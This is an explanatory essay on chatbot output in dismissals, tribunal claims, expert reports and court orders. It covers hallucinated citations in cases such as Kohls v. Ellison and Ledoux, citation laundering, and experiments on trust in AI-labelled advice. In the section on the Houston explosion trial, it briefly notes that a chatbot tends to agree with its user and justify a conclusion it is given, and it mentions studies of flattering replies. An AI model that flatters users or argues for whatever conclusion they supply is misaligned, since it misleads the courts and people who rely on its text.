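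Auerbach accepted that these lines were inappropriate because they suggested what view McLean should put forward, but he still rejected the argument. McLean had answered questions about his decision under cross-examination, and the employment tribunal believed him. The hearing transcript showed him asking for Alom's side, his letter set out his own reasoning, and the script as a whole did not presume a particular outcome.

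A chatbot's draft outcome would be harder to defend than Grey's script because it supplies the conclusion, whereas her script supplied questions and, in two places, an opinion. Grey could also have explained to the tribunal why she wrote those lines, which a chatbot can't do. But a saved prompt shows exactly what the manager asked for, and there may be no record of a conversation with HR.

The ruling is also somewhat reassuring for an employer whose manager took a chatbot's suggestion but worked through the evidence too, since a tribunal could believe that manager as it believed McLean. The manager would have to give reasons without relying on the chatbot's text. Irwin Mitchell's *Is a dismissal likely to be unfair* (2025) warns that managers who followed a complete script may struggle to explain the outcome in their own words.

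### Appeals

Alom appealed within the regulator to another director, who interviewed both McLean and Oakley before rejecting the appeal. An appeal is valuable because a second person considers the case afresh. If the second manager pastes the same notes into the same chatbot, a matching answer adds little support for the original decision.

Workers can also lose out. QLS Proctor's *Incoherent AI generated application wastes Fair Work Commission's time* (2026) describes a driver who failed to show that a platform had deactivated him unfairly, failed to get permission to appeal, and then asked the bench to revoke its decision and step aside. The bench said that AI had generated pages of material that "served only to obscure his claims", though it had still gone through them to identify his complaints.

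### Claims before a tribunal

One English claimant alleged that her employer had dismissed her for raising concerns about mouldy cheese. The Law Gazette reported that Judge Adkinson found her written statement and submissions wordy but broadly relevant, and her spoken arguments vague. She appeared to have used ChatGPT to write the documents and then added her own details. The judge accepted that she felt genuinely aggrieved but doubted that she understood whether the law supported her, and ordered her to pay a deposit and £1,000 towards the employer's costs before the claim went further. Many claimants with lawyers could not explain whistleblowing law either, but their lawyers can explain it at the hearing.

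The Workplace Relations Commission, Ireland's main body for employment disputes, advises parties in its *Guidance on the use of AI tools to prepare material for submission* (2026, revised in May) not to submit anything they could not explain at a hearing. The Commission treats every submission as the party's own and may give little or no weight to AI material that nobody has checked. It encourages but does not require parties to disclose their use of AI, and says it drafted parts of the guidance with AI. Ireland's Labour Court, which hears appeals from the Commission, also allows AI and holds parties responsible for accuracy.

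Australia has gone further. Since 20 October 2026, anyone filing documents with the Fair Work Commission, including employers, has had to disclose generative AI use and check the output, according to Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop*. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reported that the Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, expected its workload to have risen by more than 70 per cent in three years and called AI the only reasonable explanation for most of the increase. The Commission's own research, summarised by Wolters Kluwer (2026), supports his view, finding that chatbots guide applicants through the procedure, estimate their chances, and lower administrative and emotional barriers that used to make some people give up before filing.

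Some of the people who used to give up had good claims, so a larger caseload is not all waste. Greg Baker, an academic, credited AI agents with helping him win the first ruling to apply Australia's law on converting casual jobs (So, 2026, *Academic credits AI agents with assist in historic Fair Work Commission victory*). By contrast, a former Aldi worker used AI to bring an unfair-dismissal claim and kept arguing the wrong point after repeated warnings. The Fair Work Commission took the rare step of ordering him to pay A$1,230 of Aldi's costs (HRD, *Worker who used AI in 'hopeless' claim ordered to pay*).

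British judges report similar pressure. Minutes of a national meeting of tribunal users in March 2026, quoted by Addleshaw Goddard, record the judges' view that AI is contributing to more complex claims, inflated demands for compensation and more requests for emergency orders. In *CX v Secretary of State for Justice*, which Owens quotes, Judge Annand told a claimant that the tribunal would find parties easier to understand if they wrote out their points themselves, in a single document.

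### Why an employer may have to hand over its prompts

During discovery, each side in a tribunal claim may have to give the other its relevant documents. Rhodes and Hornsey point out that tribunals count anything that records information as a document, which probably includes a manager's prompts, the files uploaded with them and the chatbot's replies. These can show what the manager believed and when. If the hotel manager typed "write a letter dismissing the chef for threatening a waiter" two days before the disciplinary hearing, the chef's lawyer would need little other evidence that the manager had prejudged the case. A prompt written after the hearing, setting out the manager's own reasons, would help the employer.

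In *Alom*, the regulator left the script out of the papers, maintaining that it added nothing relevant to the hearing transcripts, and Alom obtained it only by specifically requesting it. Irwin Mitchell advises employers to hand over relevant scripts unless legal privilege protects them, which it usually does not. A worker who suspects that a manager used a chatbot should therefore ask specifically for the prompts and replies. Without starting a claim, British workers can also ask an employer for the personal data it holds about them, which would normally include a chatbot's opinion of them, though exceptions apply.

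In March 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that the South Korean games company Krafton had dismissed the leaders of Unknown Worlds, a studio it had bought, without valid cause. Krafton faced a further payment of up to $250 million for the studio, and the judge recorded that its chief executive had asked a chatbot for help with a takeover strategy. The chatbot advised on tactics and did not assess the people he dismissed, but its advice became part of the evidence about why he dismissed them.

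### Limits on automated decisions

Data-protection law separately restricts decisions made by software. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, the person consents or a specific law permits them. Britain had the same rule until 5 February 2026, when changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. British employers may now make such decisions more freely, but they must tell the worker, let the worker comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or trade-union membership.

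These rules apply to few dismissals, because a manager usually takes some part. Under the British Act, they apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement". A manager who reads the interview notes along with a chatbot's summary is probably meaningfully involved, but approving whatever Copilot recommends is probably not enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's closure of drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber's software was not a chatbot, but the same reasoning would apply to a manager who signs a chatbot's findings without reading them.

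The EU's highest court went further that December, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same logic, a chatbot's finding of guilt might count as the decision even if a manager signed the letter. British courts do not have to follow that ruling.

A British employee with enough service to claim unfair dismissal is therefore helped more by the *Burchell* questions, which apply however much software the employer used. The limits on automated decisions matter more to couriers and drivers who work through an app, since many of them are not legally employees and cannot bring that claim.

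## Expert witnesses who rely on chatbots

Chatbot text is particularly influential in an expert's report because experts, unlike most witnesses, may give opinions. If an expert copies a reply from ChatGPT into a report, the judge reads it as the opinion of a qualified person, and nobody learns that a chatbot wrote it unless somebody asks. JD Supra's *New Question for Expert Witness* points out that American federal rules generally require the witness to prepare and sign the report, but a signature doesn't show who wrote the text.

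Lawyers in American civil cases can ask expert witnesses about chatbot use before the trial. They do this at a deposition, where the witness answers the other side's questions under oath. Depositions revealed chatbot use in several of the cases below.

### Three answers from Copilot in *Matter of Weber*

In October 2024 Jonathan Schopf, a judge in Saratoga County, New York, ruled on a family dispute over a trust. The trustee had sold the trust's rental property in the Bahamas in January 2022. Her nephew, the beneficiary, argued that she should have sold it in 2004 so that he could have invested the money. His expert calculated what he had lost and used Microsoft Copilot to check the figures. In court, the expert could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, say which sources it had used or explain how it worked.

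Schopf then asked Copilot himself what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. On three computers, he got $949,070, $948,209 and $951,000, according to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*. The answers differ by only about 0.3 per cent, which is good enough for a rough check, but a spreadsheet using the fund's published returns would give the same answer every time.

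The judge also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it replied that experts should always verify them. This reply proves little, because Copilot generated it in the same way as the figures. A reply saying the figures were accurate would not have made them any better. The expert's failure to remember his prompt is a stronger objection, because it left the other side with nothing to test.

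Schopf found that the nephew had not proved that his aunt breached her duties, or that any breach had lost him money. The expert had also not addressed fund fees or tax, as Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) notes. The result therefore did not depend on the expert's use of Copilot or on Schopf's comments about AI. In those comments, Schopf said that lawyers should disclose AI-generated evidence, and that before admitting it the court should hold a hearing on whether specialists in the field generally accept it.

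### An expert on misinformation in *Kohls v. Ellison*

Minnesota restricts the spread of deepfakes meant to harm a political candidate or influence an election. When two people asked a federal court to block the law, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation. Hancock had given his notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to turn them into paragraphs. One prompt ended with "[cite]". Hancock later said that this was a note to himself and that GPT-4o must have taken it as an instruction.

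The other side noticed that Hancock's declaration cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the whole declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* and refused to consider a corrected one. She accepted that the mistakes were innocent and that Hancock was qualified. But he had signed under penalty of perjury and had not run the reference-checking software he normally uses for his academic articles. She wrote that his use of false citations "shatters his credibility with this Court".

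Hancock stood by every point he had made, and he may have been right about all of them. Provinzino excluded his declaration anyway, putting the reliability of sworn statements ahead of whatever the court could have learned from it. The court lost fairly little, because Ellison had a second expert on much the same subject, Jevin West of the University of Washington, whose declaration Provinzino admitted. She did not object to Hancock's use of AI for research, but she suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

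### Anthropic's citation and the withdrawn report in *Khoury*

Four months later, Anthropic had a similar problem with its own chatbot, Claude. Music publishers were suing the company over copyright, and the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude's prompts and replies Anthropic had to hand over. Anthropic's expert declaration on this cited an article whose supposed authors had never written together. Anthropic said that Claude had formatted the citation and that a manual check had missed the error. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, write that the expert had used Claude herself, but one of Anthropic's lawyers took responsibility for it in a statement to the court.

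The citation linked to a real article, so the court could find the source despite the wrong title and authors. The judge called the error "a plain and simple AI hallucination", struck one paragraph and held that it undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. If a lawyer did the formatting, the mistake shows poor checking but gives little reason to doubt the expert's view of sample sizes.

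In *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a federal case in Utah, ChatGPT affected much more of the expert's work. The plaintiff accused an anaesthesia practice of making false claims for government money and hired an expert to assess whether certain charges to Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes, were lawful. The expert used ChatGPT to help write the report and did not check the result. The plaintiff's lawyers learned of this at the deposition. *Expert Withdrawn After AI Use Causes 'Litany' of Errors* (Mealey's, 2025) reports invented quotations, citations and references to regulations, which are serious faults in an opinion about what regulations allow.

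The plaintiff withdrew the report and asked to bring in a new expert, so on 7 August 2025 the judge did not need to rule on whether to exclude it. The defendants, who also wanted their costs, got the case paused. The court dismissed the case on 30 September, and neither side objected. This sequence suggests that the report hurt the plaintiff's position, but the dismissal does not establish why the case ended.

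### The unpaid medical expert in Darmstadt

These reports concerned investments, deepfakes and billing. A German case comes closer to an assessment of a person. The regional court in Darmstadt had appointed a professor of oral and maxillofacial surgery to report on a plaintiff, and he billed €2,374.50. In November 2025 the judges cut his fee to zero because they were convinced that AI had produced essential parts of the report and he had not told them, according to heise online's *Court cancels fee*.

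The judges pointed to several signs. The report named the professor, with his full address, as the recipient of the court's instructions. It consisted almost entirely of short main clauses that began alike, and it repeated file numbers and dates. It also contained a stray half-sentence confirming that the author would consider preliminary work by a particular engineer, which the judges took for a leftover from a prompt. When they asked the professor about this, he replied vaguely that overall responsibility remained with him.

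None of these signs is conclusive. A tired person reusing an old template could also leave a stray half-sentence. The faults in the substance are more serious, whoever wrote the text. The professor had apparently not examined the plaintiff, and the report referred to an accident that had never happened. Even if they had not suspected AI, the judges would have paid for at most four hours, because the report contained only a page and a half of real explanation.

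The court allows experts to use digital tools if they declare them. The ruling was not yet final when the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) listed it in its 2026 guidance for publicly appointed experts, *Handreichung an öffentlich bestellte und vereidigte Sachverständige zur Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz*. The guidance limits AI to minor help, such as spelling, and requires experts to make the professional judgements themselves. Experts should also disclose the tool, the date, the prompt, what they supplied and how they checked the result. English rule-makers have also proposed an AI declaration for experts.

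Published rulings on psychologists and vocational experts who relied on a chatbot are scarce, although these experts' work consists largely of judging people. A vocational expert advises a court on what work an injured person can still do. In an invented example, one asks ChatGPT what a roofer with a damaged back could earn in an office and writes, "In my opinion, he could earn $52,000 a year." The sentence cites no article, so an opposing lawyer can't expose the chatbot's role by showing that a cited article doesn't exist. This may be one reason such rulings are scarce. The same problem arises when a custody evaluator takes a description of a parent's personality from a chatbot.

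### Two experts with the same mistakes in *Ledoux v. Outliers*

JoAnn Ledoux, a nurse, sued a company that she claimed had sold her tainted supplements, which she said led the US Army to court-martial her. In February 2026 Judge Tiffany Cartwright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington listed the false citations in Ledoux's filings (*Ledoux v. Outliers, Inc*, 2026). Some were in an expert report by James Kababick, which cited articles that did not exist or named the wrong authors. It also gave the wrong lead author, journal and year for a study of how forensic laboratories tell similar drugs apart.

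A second expert, Ronald Shippee, cited the same articles with the same errors in his report. Two specialists working separately would be unlikely to make identical mistakes, and Cartwright suspected that Ledoux's lawyer had been involved enough in the drafting to endanger the experts' independence. In a motion, the lawyer had also quoted a statement by Kababick that is not in his deposition transcript. She later admitted a role in preparing the reports. She said the false citations came from two AI tools that she did not understand how to use, as NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* reports.

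Cartwright fined the lawyer $3,000. On 18 August she excluded an expert report that Ledoux needed to keep her case going, because its invented citations made the opinions unreliable under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence. Ledoux then had too little evidence to go to trial, and Cartwright ended the case for good. Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026) reports both the fine and the dismissal, and it is uncomfortable that the client lost more than the lawyer did.

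In this case, the agreement between the two experts showed that their reports shared a source, though agreement normally makes an opinion more convincing. If the same drafting had produced no mistakes, the two reports could have seemed to confirm each other.

### The ChatGPT log in the Houston explosion trial

In January 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Residents sued the factory and 3M, alleging that 3M had not properly serviced its gas detectors. 3M hired an engineer, Autenrieth, to report independently on the accident. He charged $475 an hour and received $90,000, or about 190 hours' pay, for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

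During discovery, one of the residents' lawyers found a five-page "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. Autenrieth's deposition stopped for three hours while he gathered 350 pages of his ChatGPT conversations. In one prompt he asked for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". In another he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, based on transcripts and discovery records, established that he had used ChatGPT for significant parts of the report. The residents' lawyers put the share at more than 80 per cent, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026).

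The prompt about fault is damaging because it gives the conclusion before any analysis. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user will usually justify whatever conclusion it is given. Experts also favoured their clients long before chatbots existed, but an expert who did so only in his head left no record for the other side to quote.

In August 2026 the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and found 3M 30 per cent responsible, according to the survivors' law firm, Arnold & Itkin, in *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026). Three months earlier, another jury in the same county had cleared 3M and put the whole blame on Watson Grinding, according to Casady's *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (2026). The two trials had different plaintiffs and different juries, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the ChatGPT log.

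### Why the outcomes differ

Two more American cases from 2025 help to explain the pattern, because in both the expert's evidence survived.

In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, the head of an axe had come off its handle and injured a man's face. His expert, who had decades of experience in manufacturing, wrote that a pin through the head and handle would have made the axe safer. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head to a handle, and it gave a similar answer. *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025) reports that the judge saw "little risk" that this had impaired the expert's judgement. Because his opinion was already complete, the reply could not have shaped it and added almost nothing to it.

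The other case concerned blood-pressure medicines and NDMA, a contaminant linked to cancer. A toxicologist, Sawyer, used an AI tool to search for studies, and ten of the citations in his report were wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) reproduces both sides' arguments. The plaintiff said the errors were mostly in two pages of background. The defendants replied that Sawyer had sworn that he read nonexistent articles and took wording directly from them. Thomas Vanaskie, a retired appeal judge appointed by the court to decide such disputes, admitted Sawyer's opinions because he found the method behind them reliable. The defendants could still question Sawyer at trial and perhaps recover costs. The ruling was not tested on appeal because the defendants had already won that lawsuit.

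| Case | What the AI tool contributed | What happened to the expert's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Weber* | A check on a valuation | Rejected, partly for other reasons |
| *Kohls* | Paragraphs and two invented articles | Whole declaration excluded |
| *Ferlito* | Agreement with a finished opinion | Accepted |
| Anthropic | A badly formatted citation | One paragraph struck out, credibility reduced |
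| Blood-pressure medicines | A search for studies, ten wrong citations | Accepted, subject to questions at trial |
| *Khoury* | Draft text with invented quotations | Withdrawn by the party |
| Darmstadt | Probably much of the report | Unusable, no fee |
| *Ledoux* | Invented citations | Excluded, and the case ended |
| Houston explosion | Much of the report | Attacked through the expert's prompts |

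Dyer and colleagues conclude that greater errors bring greater penalties. The difference between Hancock and Anthropic's expert fits that conclusion, but the difference between Hancock and Sawyer does not. Sawyer had more bad citations and at first defended them under oath, whereas Hancock promptly acknowledged his mistakes, yet Vanaskie admitted Sawyer's evidence and Provinzino excluded Hancock's.

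Part of the explanation is who would judge the expert's credibility. Provinzino was deciding an early request to block a law, without a jury, so she had to decide for herself whether to trust Hancock. Vanaskie could leave Sawyer's honesty to a future jury, which would hear about the false articles. But a jury may struggle to tell which parts of a technical report depended on sources that don't exist.

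The cases also differ in whether the court could separate the AI's contribution from the expert's opinion. This was easy with Anthropic's citation and the axe. It was harder in *Khoury*, where the false references concerned the rules the expert was supposed to interpret, and in Darmstadt, where the judges doubted that the professor had formed an opinion at all. In the American cases, disclosure helped less than one might expect. Hancock's full explanation did not save his declaration, perhaps because it came after the other side had found the errors. These patterns are tentative because they rest on nine cases from different courts, at different stages.

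### The case for permitted use

Experts have long relied on tools and people they cannot fully account for, including statistical software, laboratories and junior assistants. Courts accept this when the expert can explain the result and someone else can reproduce it. The same test can work for a chatbot. If an accountant asks Copilot for a spreadsheet formula, the other side can inspect the formula and run it on published prices, so it doesn't matter who suggested it. If a toxicologist asks for studies and then reads them, the chatbot has only helped to find them, as a library catalogue would. It may also find a study that contradicts the expert, which would help the court. Parties with little money could benefit too, if experts who charge by the hour finish sooner.

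A chatbot may not give the same answer twice, as Schopf found, so the expert needs to reproduce the result another way, such as from the published prices. Experts can often show that a sentence written by a large language model is true, even though they can't trace how the model arrived at it.

A court may exclude experts even if they understand how their tools work. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had used two commercial programs, neither of them a chatbot, to compare the value of patents. The expert could not explain how the first produced its scores. He understood the second, but he gave equal weight to its factors, including the number of inventors named on the patent, without showing that they were related to value. Proposed federal Rule 707 would apply a similar reliability test to machine output that a party offers without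 an expert.

The argument for permitted use is weakest when the question is what a person is like. Suppose a psychologist gives ChatGPT her interview notes and asks whether a father lacks empathy. She can check its quotations against a recording and its test scores against the manual, but she has nothing similar for checking its answer about his empathy. The order of work in *Ferlito* would suit her better: she could write her own conclusion first and then ask ChatGPT what she had overlooked, such as an interview that points the other way. If the father's lawyer later asked whose opinion it was, she could show a draft dated before the conversation.

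## How a text gains authority as it is signed, filed and repeated

An expert who signs a chatbot's text gives it the authority of their qualifications. People who merely pass the text on can also give it authority, because lawyers, therapists and judges often assume that whoever wrote the previous document checked its contents.

### From one chat to three documents

In the invented custody example, ChatGPT's reply to the mother described 15 messages as showing "a pattern of coercive control". That phrase could reach the judge in five steps.

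1. The mother writes in her statement that the father "has shown a pattern of coercive control". She doesn't mention ChatGPT, because she agrees with it and now thinks of the phrase as her own.
2. Her therapist, who has never met the father, writes a letter stating that her client "has experienced a pattern of coercive control", and signs it with her professional title.
3. The mother's lawyer files the letter, which now has a case number and an exhibit number.
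4. A custody evaluator reads the statement and the letter, and writes that the therapist "confirms" the mother's account.
5. The judge finds the same conclusion in documents by a parent, a therapist and an evaluator, and treats it as the finding of three people.

Nobody in this chain lied. The worst mistake is the evaluator's verb, because the therapist had only her client's account and could not confirm it. The therapist could have stopped the process by writing "my client tells me", and the evaluator could have stopped it by asking what the therapist had seen for herself. The process can also involve fewer people. In Victoria, a child-protection report written with ChatGPT needed only a manager's signature to reach a court.

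### Counting one claim three times

Suppose, with invented figures, that the other evidence puts the probability of coercive control at 20 per cent, and that 60 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones appear in documents like the mother's statement. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 would be true and 800 false. The statements would contain 120 of the true claims and 160 of the false ones, so about 43 per cent of the claims that appear (120 out of 280) would be true.

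Now suppose the judge believes that three people looked into the matter separately. About 43 of the 200 true claims would appear in all three documents, compared with only about six of the 800 false ones, so the probability that the claim is true rises to about 87 per cent. Expressed as odds, the claim starts at 1 to 4 and each independent source triples the odds, giving 3 to 4 after one source and 27 to 4 after three.

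The therapist and the evaluator only repeated the mother's claim, so the correct probability of coercive control is still 43 per cent. An English family court must decide whether coercive control more likely than not occurred, so counting their reports as separate evidence reverses the finding.

In practice, repetition often adds a little evidence, because a therapist may leave out a claim she doubts. If the therapist and the evaluator each pass on 90 per cent of the true claims they receive and 75 per cent of the false ones, a claim they both repeat has about a 52 per cent probability of being true. The probability would be about 73 per cent if the evaluator read all 4,000 messages, interviewed both parents and reached the same conclusion by a method as reliable as the first. The number of signatures therefore matters much less than how each person checked the claim before signing.

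A judge may struggle to tell that several documents share a source. In *Ledoux v. Outliers*, identical citation errors revealed that two experts had a common source, but "coercive control" is a standard legal term that three authors might well choose independently.

### A Georgia order that cited two invented cases

The best-documented examples of this process involve invented court rulings, which are easy to trace from one document to the next. They concern the law more than the individuals in the case, but the same kinds of people handle the text.

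Nimat Shahid and her husband separated in July 2021, and she moved to Texas. He filed for divorce in Georgia the next year and notified her by publication, a method for spouses who cannot be found. The court granted the divorce in July 2022. In October 2023 she asked it to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

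The husband's lawyer had cited both cases in her written response and had apparently drafted the order too. Judges in many American state courts have lawyers prepare their orders, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) notes, so a reader may learn little from a judge's signature about who checked the contents.

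The appeal court cancelled the order in June 2025 and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, and without one appeal judges normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, held that the two fake cases overcame that presumption. The appeal judges made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases in the order. They could only speculate that AI had written the husband's appeal brief, in which 11 of the 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant.

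### The dog-custody appeal in San Diego

In one California case, almost the whole route of an invented judgment is known. Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in 2022. Two years later Torres asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of their dog, Kyra. A paralegal friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article by a blogger who described a nonexistent 1984 case, *Marriage of Twigg*, as a landmark on the emotional well-being of the parties in custody disputes.

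According to the appeal opinion, reproduced in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, Munoz cited *Twigg* in her sworn declaration. Her lawyer, a cousin working for free, cited it in a letter along with a second invented case, *Marriage of Teegarden*. A real case of that name concerned support payments for a sick husband. Torres's lawyer did not notice that the cited cases were invented. The court commissioner refused Torres's request and, as often happens, told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer included both invented cases in the order against Torres, and the commissioner signed it.

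On appeal, Munoz's lawyer cited the cases again. Torres's new lawyer objected that they were invented, but Munoz's lawyer insisted that *Twigg* was real and supplied a decision date and two more references, all fictitious. She eventually admitted that the case did not exist, saying she had assumed somebody had already vetted the citations because they were in the court's official record. The record contained them only because she and her client had put them there and opposing counsel had copied them.

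AI's role in this is uncertain. Nobody has established where the blogger got *Twigg*. The lawyer conceded that the later details may have come from AI tools, and the appeal judges thought AI had apparently produced the *Teegarden* citation. Most of the damage came from people forwarding text to one another, which they could have done with a made-up case in 1990. But chatbots make made-up cases much easier to produce and more realistic.

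In March 2026 the appeal court held that a judge who relies on fictional cases abuses their discretion. It said the invented principle might have affected how much weight the commissioner gave to the parties' emotional stability, and the order had mentioned Munoz's "mental state". The commissioner could also have reached the same result lawfully, because they had found that Torres had not visited the dog in the past year.

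Torres still lost, because his own lawyer had drafted the order and nobody had objected to the citations in time. He also had no transcript. The Georgia court had excused Shahid from providing one, but her opponent had written the order and she had pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The San Diego appeal judges were unwilling to reward a side that had helped put the mistake into the ruling.

### Whose job is it to check?

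Mixon's *Citation Laundering* (2026) gives the process its name. Mixon, who manages lawyers at another California appeal court and was writing in a personal capacity, compares it with property law. Someone who buys a house in good faith, relying on the public record, can sometimes keep it even if an earlier sale was defective. No such rule protects a lawyer who relies in good faith on a fake citation, because the case does not exist however many people cite it. Likewise, the phrase in the mother's statement that describes the father as controlling does not become more accurate because the therapist acted in good faith.

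Under a California standard in force since September 2025, judges who use generative AI should verify its output, including material that others prepare on their behalf. Mixon reads this as covering orders that lawyers draft. The appeal court read it more narrowly, as applying only when judges or their staff use AI themselves. In a footnote added to its opinion on 13 March, the court wrote that it was "equally important" for judges who do not use AI to check the citations in lawyers' proposed orders. It also recommended that rule-makers consider rules on the subject.

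The San Diego trial court accepts that it shares responsibility for checking. But it told the newspaper reporter Figueroa, in *How a dog visitation dispute in San Diego turned into a warning*, that in routine matters it often relies on what the parties submit unless there is "a red flag or objection". That is understandable given a heavy caseload, and it probably works for most documents. It works badly for text that several people have already accepted, because each acceptance gives the next person less reason to object. Looking up two citations takes a few minutes, but finding out what a therapist actually observed may take a phone call or a cross-examination, so a busy court is even less likely to do it.

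### Two federal opinions in 2025

Staff of two American federal judges also introduced AI errors into the judges' published opinions. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October 2025 to ask what had happened.

In New Jersey, an intern used ChatGPT for legal research on an investors' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, without telling anyone and against the judge's rules. Judge Julien Neals (2025) explained that the court then released an early draft of the opinion by mistake. Defence lawyers wrote to complain that the opinion included quotations their clients denied making, quoted passages that were not in the cited judgments, and misstated the outcomes of cases (Grassley, 2025). Neals withdrew the opinion and put the ban on generative AI in writing.

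The errors in the Mississippi case were worse because they included people. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the lawsuit. It also cited declarations by four people who, the appeal judges later wrote, "may not even exist" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather information from the case file.

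Both judges blamed a draft that had skipped the usual review, which is plausible but cannot fully explain what happened in Mississippi. Wingate's corrected order also cited a case that does not exist, although a local news outlet had publicly questioned the citation that same month. People correcting a document tend to fix the errors others have pointed out and trust the rest.

Wingate (2025) removed the original order from public view so that nobody, including self-represented litigants, would cite it in future cases. This was a sensible way to stop a faulty text from spreading, but it also hid the evidence of how the fault arose. The appeal judges thought it lucky that the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. The court could have served both purposes by keeping the order readable and marking it as withdrawn.

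In October 2026 the federal appeal court cancelled a later, longer-lasting injunction in the case and ordered a different judge to take over. AI was only part of the reason, as the court also relied on what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court decisions. It did not decide whether the state law is constitutional.

These are two of a very large number of opinions, and both came to light because opposing lawyers complained. Figueroa reports that 60 per cent of the federal judges who answered a Northwestern University survey used at least one AI tool in their work. Many of those uses are probably harmless, but nobody knows how many errors go unnoticed. In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent judges interim guidance recommending that they independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use, according to a letter from the office (2025).

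### Does an AI label make readers more sceptical?

Several experiments found that people trust text less when they believe a chatbot wrote it, which suggests that disclosing a chatbot's role would not add to the text's authority. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions and varied only the supposed author. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed that an AI, or a doctor using AI, had written it.

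The preference can reverse when the advice doesn't carry a label saying who wrote it. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 members of the public. Participants who did not know who had written the advice were more willing to act on the chatbot's version than on the lawyers'. In a separate test, people could tell the two apart somewhat better than chance, so perfect imitation does not explain the chatbot's advantage.

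But distrust of AI may not protect a reader from its mistakes. In *Do as AI Say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some as AI advice and made some of it wrong. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label, while less specialised doctors did not. Wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses worse whichever label it carried. Similarly, people who read flattering replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the AI less but changed their minds just as much.

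People also sometimes give more weight to advice from a machine than from other people, at least for numbers. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise the guess. On average, they moved 45 per cent of the way towards advice attributed to an algorithm and 30 per cent towards the same advice attributed to other people. In another experiment, national-security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

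None of these experiments tested judges or jurors, and none used a description of an absent parent or colleague. A judge who has to give written reasons after hearing the other side may resist bad advice better than a doctor filling in an online questionnaire. In *Godwin v Godwin*, the judge became more cautious on learning that witnesses had used ChatGPT. But the results suggest that the mother in the custody example has a reason to leave ChatGPT's name out, since readers would rate her statement lower if she included it. They also suggest that telling the judge about ChatGPT might lower the judge's opinion of the phrase without removing its influence.

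### Published AI summaries in *Re B*

A court can use a chatbot openly, as an English family judge did in *Re B* [2026] EWFC 107 (B), the case about a baby's fractured skull. The mother read at the level of an 11-year-old and the father at the level of a child of about eight. Judge Hesford published her full judgment in one document with two simplified versions by Copilot, a short story in plain prose and a bulleted list with emojis. A note at the top named the tool. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains the work of the family courts, thinks this may be a first, although English judges had previously written simplified judgments themselves.

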